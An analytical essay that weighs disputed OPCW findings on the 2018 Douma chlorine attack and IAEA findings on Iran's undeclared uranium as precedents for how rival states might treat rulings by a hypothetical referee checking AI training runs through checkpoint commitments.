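# Contested OPCW and IAEA findings as precedents for refereeing AI training disputes between rival states

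## What the OPCW, the IAEA and an AI training referee can decide

Many arms-control treaties have inspectorates, technical staffs that check whether states comply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Both have made findings that the accused state refused to accept. OPCW investigators concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine cylinders on the city of Douma in April 2018, but Syria and its ally Russia rejected the conclusion. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at several places that Iran had not declared, but Iran maintains that it declared everything it had to.

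These disputes bear on a proposal by AI governance researchers. States that distrust each other could agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and check each other's training by having a neutral party repeat small parts of the computation. Suppose that under such an agreement, one state declares a training run and its rival objects that a particular step cannot have happened as declared. A referee repeats the disputed arithmetic and rules against one of them. The losing state can then concede, blame a faulty chip, accuse the referee of working for its rival, or leave the agreement.

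No AI training referee exists, and nothing that American and Chinese officials have announced would create one. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and agreed to build a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official texts in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel still had no start date in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, Donald Trump told reporters that the two sides needed some "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, found no details about them. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that the two leaders were far apart on international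 rules. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

So the evidence on how a state would treat a referee's ruling has to come from other fields. The existing inspectorates in those fields have the power to decide less than news reports tend to suggest.

### The OPCW: investigators report, states judge

The OPCW has three main organs. The Technical Secretariat, the staff led by a Director-General, inspects and reports. The Conference of the States Parties, which consists of all 193 member states, oversees the Convention and elects the 41 member states of the Executive Council.

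For Syria, the Secretariat split the factual work between two teams. Its Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) established whether chemical weapons had been used in a given incident, but not who had used them. Attribution, or identifying who was responsible, was at first the job of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW ran with the United Nations from 2015 until its mandate lapsed in 2017. In June 2018 the Conference voted to give this job to the Secretariat, which created the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). The IIT began work a year later. It could take up only incidents in which the FFM had found use or likely use and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had reached no final conclusion.

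The IIT's report on Douma (OPCW, 2023) states that the team "is not a judicial body" and cannot assign criminal responsibility to individuals or make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention. The team separates factual findings from legal ones. It may find that a certain helicopter dropped a certain cylinder on a certain roof, but it leaves others to decide whether the government that flew the helicopter thereby broke the law and what should follow. It prepares its files chiefly for the OPCW's own political organs, but also for a UN body that collects evidence on Syria for courts that may one day try the cases.

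The IIT also cannot compel anyone to provide evidence or access, so it depended on voluntary cooperation from states, organisations and witnesses. Syria had a duty to cooperate under both the Convention and a 2013 Security Council resolution, which entitled OPCW staff to "immediate and unfettered access" to any site they had grounds to visit. The IIT repeatedly asked for access to the Douma sites and never got it. An investigative body can therefore be denied access to which it has a clear legal right, and its report will then rest on whatever evidence it could collect from outside.

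The OPCW's Executive Council and Conference of the States Parties judge whether a state has complied with the Convention. *The 3rd Report of the OPCW Confirms the Government's Use of Chlorine*, by the rights group Syrians for Truth and Justice (STJ), describes the procedure. The Council considers doubts about compliance and cases of non-compliance, and brings a matter to the Conference if it sees fit. In cases "of particular gravity and urgency" it takes the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Executive Council needs two thirds of all its members to decide matters of substance. The Conference tries for consensus and, if that fails, can decide by two thirds of those voting. No single state has a veto in either body, which is a large part of why states that expect to lose there dislike the procedure.

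### "Reasonable grounds"

Every finding needs a standard of proof, the level of certainty investigators must reach before they report a conclusion. The IIT's standard is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which it defines as a sufficient and reliable body of information supporting the conclusion. According to the IIT, international fact-finding bodies and commissions of inquiry consistently use the same standard.

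The IIT's standard of proof is closer to the one the International Criminal Court applies to arrest warrants than to the one it applies to convictions. The court's judges must find reasonable grounds to believe that a person committed a crime before they issue a warrant, and they need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The IIT's standard does not require investigators to rule out every other explanation. In the Douma case, they did investigate the alternative scenarios that Syria and other states put forward, and reported that they could obtain no concrete information to support them.

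The IIT also reaches its conclusions "holistically", weighing laboratory results, witness statements, satellite images, computer models and other evidence together and asking whether they are consistent. Because no single measurement decides the finding, one weak piece of evidence need not overturn it. But a hostile government can attack the pieces one at a time, and an outsider who has not read the witness statements or handled the samples cannot redo the whole assessment to see who is right.

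The IIT's standard of proof is not weak, and it suits a body that has to reach useful findings about an event in a war zone it could not enter. But a government can still reply "you have not proved it" and be correct in a narrow sense, because the IIT never claimed the level of proof that a criminal court requires.

### The IAEA: inspectors, Director General, Board

The IAEA's checking system is called safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors use accounting records, visits, cameras and samples to confirm that none of it has gone missing. Under the agency's Statute, inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who heads the staff and passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 member states, can find non-compliance by a simple majority of those voting. It then calls on the state to put things right and reports the matter to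 all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

Attribution rarely arises as a question here. When inspectors find uranium at a site in Iran, nobody needs a special team to work out which government is responsible for the site. The hard question is whether the state's declaration is complete. A declaration can be correct in every line and still leave out a building. Inspectors can check the declared items by visiting them, but they will find an omission only if something leads them to it.

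The IAEA (2025) Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran illustrates the division of labour. The Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by relying on a report by the Director General, without taking measurements itself. It also recalled five earlier resolutions, going back to June 2020, that had called on Iran to cooperate. The Board said Iran had impeded verification, sanitised locations and not given "technically credible explanations" for the uranium particles, but it did not claim to have found a bomb programme. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act without showing that a state diverted material if it finds that the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place.

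That rule places much of the burden on the state, whereas in Syria the OPCW's IIT had to build a positive case about what happened on one evening. The IAEA can report that a state has failed to account for something, and the Board can treat the failure itself as the breach. The state then complains that it is being asked to prove a negative.

Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA can compel a state to act against its will. They can restrict a member's rights and privileges or refer the case to the Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions unless Russia, China, the United States, France or Britain vetoes them. Iran and Syria have no veto, but Russia used its own to protect Syria. In a dispute over AI training between the United States and China, the state found in violation could veto any measure against it. An AI agreement modelled on either inspectorate therefore couldn't rely on the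 Security Council for enforcement in the dispute it was designed to handle.

### What an AI referee would rule on

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which are close to random when training begins. In each training step, the computer runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A large run repeats this many thousands of times. Every so often the developer saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that step along with the optimizer state, the running tallies that the training software uses to decide how much to change each weight next. Anyone with a checkpoint, the data and the software can resume the run from that point or repeat a stretch of it.

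A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing even one number in a checkpoint changes its fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second checkpoint with the same fingerprint. A state could therefore hand over the fingerprints of its checkpoints during a training run while keeping the checkpoints secret. If a dispute came up a year later, the state could not pass off altered checkpoints as the originals, because the fingerprints would not match.

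The dispute game uses these fingerprints to settle a disagreement between two parties who report different results for the same computation. They compare fingerprints along the run to find the first mismatch, then compare more finely within the stretch just before it, until they reach a single operation whose inputs they agree on but whose output they dispute. The referee recomputes only that operation. If each round halves the disputed stretch, a run of a million steps is narrowed to one step in about twenty rounds. The referee never needs its own data centre, and the result does not depend on how much it trusts either side.

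No treaty body has ever issued such a ruling, so comparing it with an inspectorate's finding is a matter of inference. On the narrow point, the referee would do better than the OPCW or the IAEA. It would not need a "reasonable grounds" standard, because the recomputed number either matches a party's claim or does not (provided that different machines can reproduce the same numbers exactly, which takes some engineering). Attribution would also take almost no extra work. The OPCW needed a second team, whose mandate was contested, to go from finding that chlorine was used to identifying the forces that dropped it. In a dispute game, each party has already signed its own commitments, so a wrong output can be traced to the party that committed to it.

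But the ruling would establish only that one party made a false claim about one operation. It would not establish why, because a defective chip, a software bug and deliberate cheating can all produce the same wrong number. Nor would it settle whether the error matters under the agreement, which lawyers and diplomats could dispute for months. It also would not show whether a state had declared all its training runs. A state could win every dispute about its declared runs while training a different model in an undeclared data centre. The IAEA has spent years pursuing roughly this kind of suspicion in Iran.

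An AI agreement would therefore still need a body of states, like the OPCW's Executive Council or the IAEA's Board of Governors, to decide whether the referee's number amounts to a breach. The referee would replace part of the inspectors' work but not the vote, and governments would still dispute votes that went against them.

### Three senses of "accept"

People who argue about these cases often use "accept" to mean three different things, and whether a rival state would accept a ruling depends on which one they mean.

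A state may accept a finding as true by admitting that what it describes happened. Iran does not do this, and the 2025 resolution records Iran's position that it has declared all the nuclear material and activities its agreement requires. That position is inconsistent with what the inspectors found.

A state may accept or reject a body's authority to make a finding. Syria belonged to the OPCW and had dealt with its inspectors for years, but Bashar al-Assad's government regarded the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) as illegitimate and would not work with it. That objection did not depend on what the team concluded about Douma.

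An accused state may also accept a finding in practice by doing what the finding requires. The clearest example involved an accusation rather than a formal finding. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed large numbers of people in the Ghouta district outside Damascus. Western governments blamed Syria and threatened air strikes. Syria denied responsibility, and no admission from that time is on record, but within weeks it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It then surrendered a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes for destruction.

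The Ghouta case shows that a state can do much of what its accusers want without conceding anything about the facts. Similarly, a state that lost an AI ruling could insist that the referee was wrong, but still return to the last undisputed checkpoint and retrain from there under observation. Conversely, it could agree that the number was wrong, attribute the error to a bad chip, and keep using the model.

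Which sense matters most depends on the state. A rival that fears what the model can do will care mainly about conduct, and may not mind much if the other side keeps denying everything. Third countries deciding whether to support penalties need to know whether the finding is true, and they will also be weighing the denials. Unlike conduct and legal positions, belief leaves no public record, and a government's denial is poor evidence of what it believes. Syrian commanders, for example, presumably knew where their helicopters had flown that evening well before any investigator did.

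## Douma: the OPCW's finding and the case against it

Douma lies about ten kilometres north-east of Damascus. Syrian government forces besieged it and the rest of eastern Ghouta for five years, and by late March 2018 it was the last part of the area in rebel hands. Jaysh al-Islam, the armed group that held it, was negotiating through Russian officers, but the talks broke down on 6 April and heavy air strikes resumed. On the evening of 7 April, reports spread online that a chemical attack had killed dozens of people in Douma. Jaysh al-Islam negotiated its surrender the next morning.

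Russian officers visited one of the buildings on 9 April, and Russia's defence ministry announced that its people had found no evidence of chemical weapons. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France launched air strikes on Syria in response to the attack. Inspectors from the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) first reached the building on 21 April, with Russian military police guarding the site. By then all four governments had publicly committed to a position on whether chemical weapons had been used.

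### What the inspectors found

The FFM examined two apartment buildings. At the first, Location 2, a yellow industrial gas cylinder lay on a rooftop balcony with its front end in a hole in the floor. At the second, Location 4, another cylinder lay on a bed in a room with a hole in its roof. The team collected samples of concrete, wood, fabric, paint and metal from both places. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical had been used as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine and "was likely molecular chlorine", or chlorine gas. The team thought it "possible" that the cylinders were the source.

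"Reactive chlorine" also covers the active ingredient in household bleach, so this wording did not rule out the theory that somebody had splashed bleach to fake an attack. The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) worked on the case from January 2021 to December 2022 and went further on every point. Its January 2023 report concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of an elite unit called the Tiger Forces, took off from Dumayr airbase and dropped both cylinders between 19:10 and 19:40. The cylinder at Location 2 ruptured and released its chlorine quickly, killing 43 people, whom the IIT identified by name: 7 men, 17 women and 19 children. The cylinder at Location 4 leaked slowly into an empty building and mildly affected the first people to arrive.

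### How the IIT reached its conclusion

Chlorine gas reacts so readily that it disappears within hours, so inspectors arriving two weeks later could not have measured it. Chemists instead look for the compounds it leaves behind, including chlorinated phenols, ring-shaped molecules to which chlorine atoms attach one at a time. Bleach can attach three of these atoms. Attaching a fourth, which produces tetrachlorophenol, takes chlorine gas at high concentration, and according to the OPCW report no scientist has documented bleach doing it. Laboratories found tetrachlorophenol in concrete from the room under the rooftop cylinder, and in a pillow cover and flakes of wall paint from Location 4.

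Some pesticides also contain tetrachlorophenol, but as a minor impurity in pentachlorophenol, a related compound that the laboratories did not find in the samples. The distribution of chlorinated phenols was also consistent with gas escaping from the roof. Concrete near the cylinder contained the more heavily chlorinated phenols, debris from the street contained only lightly chlorinated ones, and a control sample from 20 metres beyond the entrance contained no reportable amount.

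The wood is perhaps even harder to explain away. Conifer wood from the basement of Location 2 and from the bed at Location 4 contained both trichlorophenol and bornyl chloride, and chlorine gas is the only single chemical that produces both. Nobody had published this in April 2018, so a forger would have had to fake a chemical signature that specialists did not yet know about. The forger would have had to treat large pieces of timber with acid and bleach in separate stages, rinse them thoroughly in between, and guess which pieces the inspectors would pick.

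The weakest chemical evidence is the concrete sample from Location 2 that contained tetrachlorophenol. A third party collected it on 8 April, and the IIT had to reconstruct who had held it until a laboratory received it in late July. But FFM inspectors collected the conifer wood from both buildings, and the pillow cover and paint from Location 4. The case for chlorine gas therefore doesn't depend on the third party's sample, although the case at Location 2 would be weaker without it.

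For the ballistics, one expert calculated each cylinder's impact speed, and another used those speeds to work out how it could have got there. At Location 4 the cylinder had landed almost flat, and it needed a speed of at least 50 to 60 metres per second to break through the reinforced concrete. The tallest neighbouring building rose only 16 metres above the hole, and an object falling that far reaches √(2 × 9.8 × 16), or about 18 metres per second. When engineers dropped a replica cylinder from that height onto a replica roof, it did not go through. The experts put the minimum drop at between 100 and 166 metres. They also concluded that the cylinder was moving at less than 125 metres per second, because a faster impact would have damaged the bedroom floor as well.

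At Location 2, a simulation produced a similar crater with an impact at 55 metres per second and the cylinder's nose pointing down at 45 degrees. The experts never agreed on the height of the drop, because some thought the cylinder had hit a wall before the floor. Other traces supported a fall from the air. The paint on the cylinder carried the grid pattern of a metal mesh on the rooftop. The cylinder's exposed end looked white in a video from just after the incident, but yellow in photographs from the next day. The IIT interpreted the white as frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and chills the metal.

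Between the first photographs of the scene and the FFM's visit, somebody rotated the rooftop cylinder and removed most of the metal frame that had held it. The IIT judged these changes immaterial to its overall analysis, citing the attention it had paid to the credibility of its sources. But it had to reconstruct the original scene from photographs and videos that other people took before any inspector arrived.

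To study the deaths, the IIT gave anonymised accounts from 55 people to a toxicologist who had never worked on the case, and obtained two independent computer models of how the gas would have spread. In the models, chlorine cut off escape from the third-floor apartments after about 20 seconds and from the second-floor apartments after a minute, and reached lethal levels on every floor within three minutes. Residents had gone to the basement to shelter from the bombing. Chlorine is heavier than air, so the usual advice in a chemical attack was to climb. People who followed this advice climbed towards a cylinder they did not know was there, and most of the dead lay on the stairs and the first and second floors. The IIT conceded that none of the victims' symptoms was exclusive to chlorine. It relied on how well the symptoms fit the samples, the gas models and the position of the bodies.

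The team also tested Syria's and Russia's versions of events. In these, rebels or rescuers carried the cylinders in by hand, dropped them from a neighbouring building or launched them from the ground, and then doused the rooms in bleach or brought in bodies from elsewhere. The drop tests ruled out the neighbouring building. The damage to the cylinders did not fit manual placement, and the IIT found no rocket motor or other sign of a ground launch. Verified images of the bodies showed no blunt or penetrating wounds, and full rigor mortis in the early hours of 8 April meant the victims had died no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier.

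Both governments had also argued that a chemical attack would have been pointless for an army already winning. The IIT responded by citing people with knowledge of the surrender talks, who said that the attack's pressure on civilians, together with threats of heavier shelling, played a key part in Jaysh al-Islam's decision to surrender.

The IIT did all this without visiting Douma, because Syria did not give its members visas. It could not examine the cylinders either. The FFM had sealed them and left them in Syrian custody, on the understanding that nobody would move or open them without the OPCW's written permission. In July 2021 Syria told the OPCW that an air strike had destroyed them the month before, at a site 60 kilometres from where the inspectors had left them. Syria never explained the move. In December 2021 the IIT invited Syria to suggest evidence or lines of inquiry and got no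 answer. Russia replied to a similar request by restating its view that the IIT had no lawful mandate.

### Russia's and Syria's case

Both governments set out their objections when the Security Council discussed the IIT's findings on 7 February 2023. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2023), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that for Russia the IIT "does not exist" and that Russia would "reject in advance any products" of its work. He declined to discuss the report in detail but disputed much of it.

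Nebenzia said that members of the White Helmets, a Western-funded rescue organisation that worked in rebel areas, had carried the cylinders into the buildings and staged the scene. He asked how a 100-kilogramme cylinder could break through a roof and bounce off a bed without damaging the building. He said the hole lacked the bent steel reinforcement that such a blow would leave, and that one of the cylinders showed no damage. He also asked how the IIT could have analysed cylinders that no longer existed.

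An outsider can check these claims, and the IIT's evidence weighs against them. The team published photographs of steel bars at Location 2 bent towards the inside of the building. Its specialists recorded deformations on both cylinders. It calculated that a full cylinder with its frame weighed nearly 300 kilogrammes, three times the figure Nebenzia gave. The team never claimed to have handled the cylinders after their destruction, and worked from the photographs, measurements and metal fragments that the FFM had gathered in 2018. Nebenzia also found it absurd that victims would run towards the gas, but the advice to climb explains why they would. The bounce is the least certain part of the IIT's reconstruction, since its experts described it only as possible.

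Other claims depended on witnesses. Nebenzia said that residents of the building had not recognised the dead as their neighbours, and that many people had seen bodies with bullet and blast wounds arrive from nearby areas. Syria's ambassador, Bassam Sabbagh, recalled that in April 2018 Syria and Russia had brought 17 witnesses from Douma to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The witnesses told a press conference that the attack was fabricated. Sabbagh complained that the FFM had never interviewed them.

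Such testimony carries less weight because people from Douma may not have been free to speak. The IIT received indications it considered reliable that people with knowledge of the incident, including doctors, nurses and first responders, faced threats and intimidation, though it said it drew no conclusion about the perpetrators from this. In December 2024, after Assad had fled to Russia, three medics told the news agency AFP that his government had coerced their testimony about the attack. By then they had reasons to distance themselves from the old government, so their word does not prove that a helicopter dropped chlorine, but it makes denials from Douma's medical staff under Assad hard to treat as free testimony.

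Both ambassadors put more effort into attacking how the OPCW had handled its evidence. They argued that inspectors should rely only on material with a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held an item between collection and analysis. Nebenzia quoted the UN's 2013 investigators in Syria, who had said they could not independently verify chemical weapons use without samples that had a chain of custody. He said that the OPCW now accepted material from open sources and the White Helmets, and that the White Helmets made no secret of their bias. Sabbagh asked where in the Convention the OPCW had found the "best practices" it claimed to follow.

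The outside concrete sample shows that this complaint had some basis, but the two governments were partly responsible for the problem they described. The investigators could not get visas, so they had to use what other people had collected, and the cylinders disappeared while Syria had custody of them. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied that his staff compared different kinds of information from different sources and accepted what independent sources confirmed. He said he had a list of at least 20 international bodies that used the "reasonable grounds" standard, and that Russia's own civil code contained the phrase. He was about to explain why his investigators had rejected the theories of ground delivery when the Council's president stopped him because the interpreters were leaving at one o'clock. Nebenzia then said that Arias had not answered his questions.

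Russia and Syria also cited the air strikes of 14 April 2018. Nebenzia said that Washington, London and Paris had identified and punished a culprit without waiting for an investigation. Sabbagh said the IIT had taken years to reach the accusation those governments had made within hours, and that it issued its report only to justify their attack. Both men recalled that Colin Powell, then the American secretary of state, had presented false claims about Iraqi weapons in the same chamber twenty years earlier. Because they had already carried out the strikes, the three governments, all influential OPCW members, had a strong interest in a finding against Syria. Russia had an interest in the opposite finding, since it had denied the attack within two days and the IIT had credible information that Russian forces shared Dumayr airbase with the Tiger Forces. None of this shows that pressure from either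 side changed the laboratories' findings.

Sabbagh and Nebenzia also argued that the IIT was unlawful from the start. Sabbagh noted that only 82 of the OPCW's 193 members had voted for the decision that led to its creation.

### The dissenting inspectors

The most damaging criticism came from two of the OPCW's own inspectors, Ian Henderson and Brendan Whelan, who disputed how the FFM reached its conclusions. Russia and Syria have cited them ever since. Nearly everyone who writes about their case has taken a side. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* is by a writer who has published a book disputing claims that rebels faked the attacks. The journalist Aaron Maté has campaigned for the two inspectors for years, and Whelan has written his own account. The three agree on more of the facts than their tone suggests.

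Henderson studied the two cylinders and concluded, in a 15-page engineering assessment, that someone had more probably placed them by hand than dropped them from the air. The FFM's final report did not mention his conclusion, and in May 2019 a group of academics sceptical of the official account published a leaked copy of the assessment. Al-Bab says Henderson did the study on his own initiative, without formal approval. The OPCW explained the omission by saying that his work bore on who was responsible, which the FFM had no mandate to consider, and that he had been told to give it to the IIT.

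That explanation has some logic. Only the Syrian government and its allies were flying aircraft over Douma, so a finding that a cylinder fell from the air nearly identifies the culprit. But the explanation fits poorly with the FFM's decision to commission three outside experts to study the same impacts. All three concluded that the cylinder at Location 2 had made the hole in the roof. The FFM drew on engineering work that supported an impact but treated a study with contrary findings as outside its mandate. The three expert reports are not public, so outsiders cannot compare their assumptions with Henderson's.

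The IIT considered his assessment, commissioned new drop tests and brought in two experts who had not worked on the incident. The results contradict his assessment. The IIT's work makes it unlikely that the OPCW wanted to suppress his study, though the IIT published its answer almost four years after the FFM's final report.

Whelan's complaint was about the victims. A chemist with more than sixteen years at the OPCW, he went to Syria with the FFM and was the chief author of its first draft report. Al-Bab points out that he never visited Douma, because he had not done the training for field deployment, and worked from the OPCW's office in Damascus. In June 2018 he and colleagues travelled to Germany to consult military toxicologists, who, as Maté reports it, thought the deaths did not look like chlorine poisoning. The victims seemed to have collapsed almost at once, in piles in the middle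 of two rooms, without trying to escape, and had foamed heavily at the mouth and nose. According to the then head of the OPCW's laboratory, the experts raised the possibility of a staged attack.

Whelan's draft was more than 100 pages long and included this opinion. The OPCW instead released a 34-page interim report and held the rest back for further analysis. Maté says that senior officials first tried to issue a doctored version, and that Whelan stopped them with a last-minute email. The OPCW says that Whelan and the other drafters "expressly confirmed in writing" that they agreed to the version it published. Both statements could be true, since they may refer to different texts.

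The final report came out in March 2019, six months after Whelan left. It did not include the toxicologists' opinion or mention the trip to Germany. Whelan (2026) writes that he protested to Arias that month and raised a second omission. He says the draft had recorded that trichlorophenol levels in the samples were no higher than one would expect in the natural environment. He wrote again in April, and Arias answered in June by reminding him of his secrecy agreement. When Whelan then approached two former colleagues, the Director-General's office told them "to not engage with this person". Whelan adds that the official who controlled access to Arias had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the air strikes.

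Leaving the toxicologists' opinion out of the report was a serious failing. The FFM consulted them on the cause of more than 40 deaths, received an opinion that contradicted its eventual finding, and did not tell readers about it or explain why it disagreed. Its reasons may have been good, but Maté writes that the OPCW has never given any.

It is much less clear that the opinion would have reversed the finding, as Whelan believes it would have. The IIT's gas models suggest why people had no time to get out. The IIT estimated at least 1,000 parts per million of chlorine at Location 2, and its report cites medical literature in which concentrations above 400 kill within minutes. It attributed the foam to acids that form when chlorine meets moist tissue. On trichlorophenol, it could point to the control sample and to the more heavily chlorinated compound that bleach is not known to produce.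 Maté objects that the IIT's toxicologist worked mainly from selected witness accounts and never addressed the Germans' argument about foaming, and a direct reply to the Germans would certainly have been more convincing. But anyone who rejects chlorine as the cause needs another explanation for 43 deaths, and the laboratories found no nerve agent and the verified images showed no wounds.

Whelan's position is also narrower than the conclusion Russia and Syria drew from it. He says his March 2019 letter objected to bias in the investigation and did not dispute that a chemical attack might have happened. According to Al-Bab, his draft listed a non-chemical incident as one possible explanation of the deaths, reached no firm conclusion and did not rule out a chemical attack.

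The OPCW treated both men's conduct as a breach of security. It had already suspended Henderson, and an internal inquiry interviewed 29 witnesses. In February 2020 the inquiry accused the pair of "deliberate and premeditated breaches of confidentiality", although it lacked the evidence to show that Whelan had leaked Henderson's study. Arias told member states that the two were not whistleblowers and that their conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". He also called their information about the investigation manifestly incomplete, which may well be true, since much of the FFM's analysis took place after Whelan left. But the complaint is odd coming from the OPCW, whose secrecy rules also kept most of the analysis from outside experts.

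### What the tribunal decided

The OPCW censured Whelan and barred him from working there again. He appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes between international bodies and their staff. The tribunal ruled in his favour in late 2025, but the judgment got little attention until Whelan and his supporters publicised it at the end of April 2026.

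According to a summary on the pro-Whelan Substack kevorkalmassian, the judges found that the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges and had denied him due process. They set aside its disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 and ordered it to pay him €20,000 in moral damages and €2,000 in costs. He had initially asked for €350,000, according to Al-Bab.

The tribunal did not decide what happened at Douma. Al-Bab and the Substack summary agree on this, though they support opposite sides of the dispute. The judges did not weigh the toxicologists' opinion against the IIT's gas models, or Henderson's calculations against the drop tests. They also did not need to decide whether Whelan had broken the confidentiality rules, because an employer can lose such a case over an unfair procedure even if the charge is true.

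Whelan's supporters attach more importance to what the OPCW disclosed while defending itself. It told the tribunal, when complaining that his letters to Arias contained secret information, that the toxicologists' information "was not included in the Final Report". This confirms that the OPCW left their opinion out, as leaked documents had already indicated. Whelan and Maté present it as an admission of a cover-up, but it does not establish that the toxicologists were right, or why the FFM set their view aside. Another disclosure reflects worse on the OPCW's candour. The OPCW argued that Whelan had no right to see member states' questions about the interim report because he had handed over his Douma files by 12 July 2018, although Arias had earlier written to him that he remained on the team until 3 August.

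### Objections to facts, method and authority

The objections to the Douma finding fall into three groups, and each would need a different kind of answer.

Some objections are factual claims that the cylinder could not have made the hole, that the victims did not die of chlorine, or that somebody brought the bodies from elsewhere. Better evidence can settle these, at least for readers willing to look at it. The IIT answered most of the physical claims with drop tests and wood samples. The German toxicologists' opinion is the strongest remaining factual objection, and a published, point-by-point response from other toxicologists would do more to resolve it than further speeches.

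The objections about method concern outside samples, secret expert reports, an omitted opinion and the treatment of two dissenters. Some of these objections are justified, even if the finding is correct. An inspectorate can reduce them with better procedures, such as a rule that it must publish contrary expert advice and its reasons for rejecting it. The suspicion that Western governments pressured the OPCW after their air strikes is also an objection about method. Outsiders cannot test this suspicion directly, so they judge it by how open the organisation is, and the OPCW was not very open about its Douma investigation.

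Another objection is that the IIT had no authority to make a finding at all. Taken literally, Nebenzia's promise to reject the team's products "in advance" would cover even a report that cleared Syria. Evidence and good procedure cannot answer this objection, because it does not depend on what the investigators did. Syria's objection lapsed for political reasons. The government that refused to recognise the team fell in December 2024, its successor began working with the inspectors, and the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

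## Iran: the IAEA's findings and Tehran's case against them

Iran's dispute with the IAEA predates the one over Douma and concerns what Iran left out of its declarations. It began in 2002, when an Iranian exile group named nuclear sites that Tehran had hidden from inspectors. The investigation that followed uncovered secret work, some of which violated Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), the Board of Governors first found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. The Board reported the case to the Security Council the following February, and the Council had passed six resolutions on it by 2010.

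The question of whether Iran had worked on a bomb remained open until 2015. That year, Iran and six world powers agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Alongside that deal, Iran answered questions about possible weapons work. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's Director General, concluded in a "final assessment" for the Board that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. On 15 December 2015 the Board adopted a resolution stating that "this closes the Board's consideration" of the matter, but it did not declare Iran innocent.

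In early 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. On 27 September Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had been storing nuclear equipment at another warehouse, in the city's Turquzabad district. By 2019 the IAEA had questions about four places that Iran had never declared: Turquzabad, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and a site near the town of Abadeh that the agency calls Marivan. In November 2024 the Board asked for a full assessment. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, delivered it on 31 May 2025 as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), GOV/2025/25.

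### How inspectors detect undeclared uranium

Part of the IAEA's case rests on environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe floors, walls and equipment with clean cloths and laboratories search the cloths for particles too small to see. Milling or chemically converting uranium releases such particles, which settle in cracks and remain after ordinary cleaning. The laboratories then measure each particle's uranium isotopes, which are forms of the element that differ in weight.

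Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A particle with a higher share of uranium-235 has been enriched, while one with a lower share is depleted uranium, which enrichment leaves behind. Uranium-236 is almost absent in nature and forms inside reactors, so even a trace of it suggests the batch was once mixed with reactor uranium. Particles with natural isotope proportions can also be "anthropogenic", or man-made, if their chemical form shows they were processed.

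A particle cannot show when the work took place, how much uranium there was or who brought it. The IAEA therefore asks the state where the particles came from and checks the answer against their composition, satellite images and any other evidence. It calls an answer "technically credible" only if it passes these checks.

### Lavisan-Shian and the missing metal

Lavisan-Shian in Tehran housed a physics research centre and later an institute that served the defence ministry. Iran demolished the buildings and cleared the ground before inspectors first visited in June 2004, and the agency later decided that returning to take samples would be pointless. The agency's case about the site relies on documents, photographs and accounting.

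In 2019 the IAEA obtained indications that somebody in Iran had drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003. It sent Iran questions and photographs that July and got no reply. In an earlier report with the same title (May 2022), the agency placed the work at Lavisan-Shian and counted ten such discs, weighing about 10 kilograms in all. It was more specific about their purpose in the 2025 report, concluding that Iran used the metal to make explosively driven neutron sources. These small devices release neutrons when a shock wave crushes them, and in a bomb those neutrons start the chain reaction. Iran allegedly built small test versions and set them off at least twice, on 15 February and 3 July 2003.

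The agency traced the metal to the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, where Iran had run secret conversion experiments between 1995 and 2000. Iran declared these only in 2003. Inspectors could not accurately measure the uranium in the leftover waste at the time, so they accepted Iran's figure and sealed the material. In March 2022 Iran sent the waste and metal, which it declared as 302.7 kilograms of uranium, to its conversion plant at Isfahan and dissolved them, which allowed inspectors to measure the uranium.

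The inspectors found that the tanks also held uranium from somewhere else, but they could calculate how much of the mixture came from the laboratory. Nearly all the laboratory's uranium came from a single foreign supplier and had a known trace of uranium-236. The extra uranium had none, so it diluted the trace. If the laboratory's uranium contains uranium-236 at level *c* and the mixture contains it at level *m*, the laboratory's share of the mixture is *m*/*c*. For example, if *m* is nine tenths of *c*, nine tenths of the mixture is laboratory uranium. The inspectors calculated that the waste had held less uranium than Iran declared in 2003, and the gap was far larger than measurement error could explain. Some of the uranium that Iran had put into the experiments was therefore missing from its accounts.

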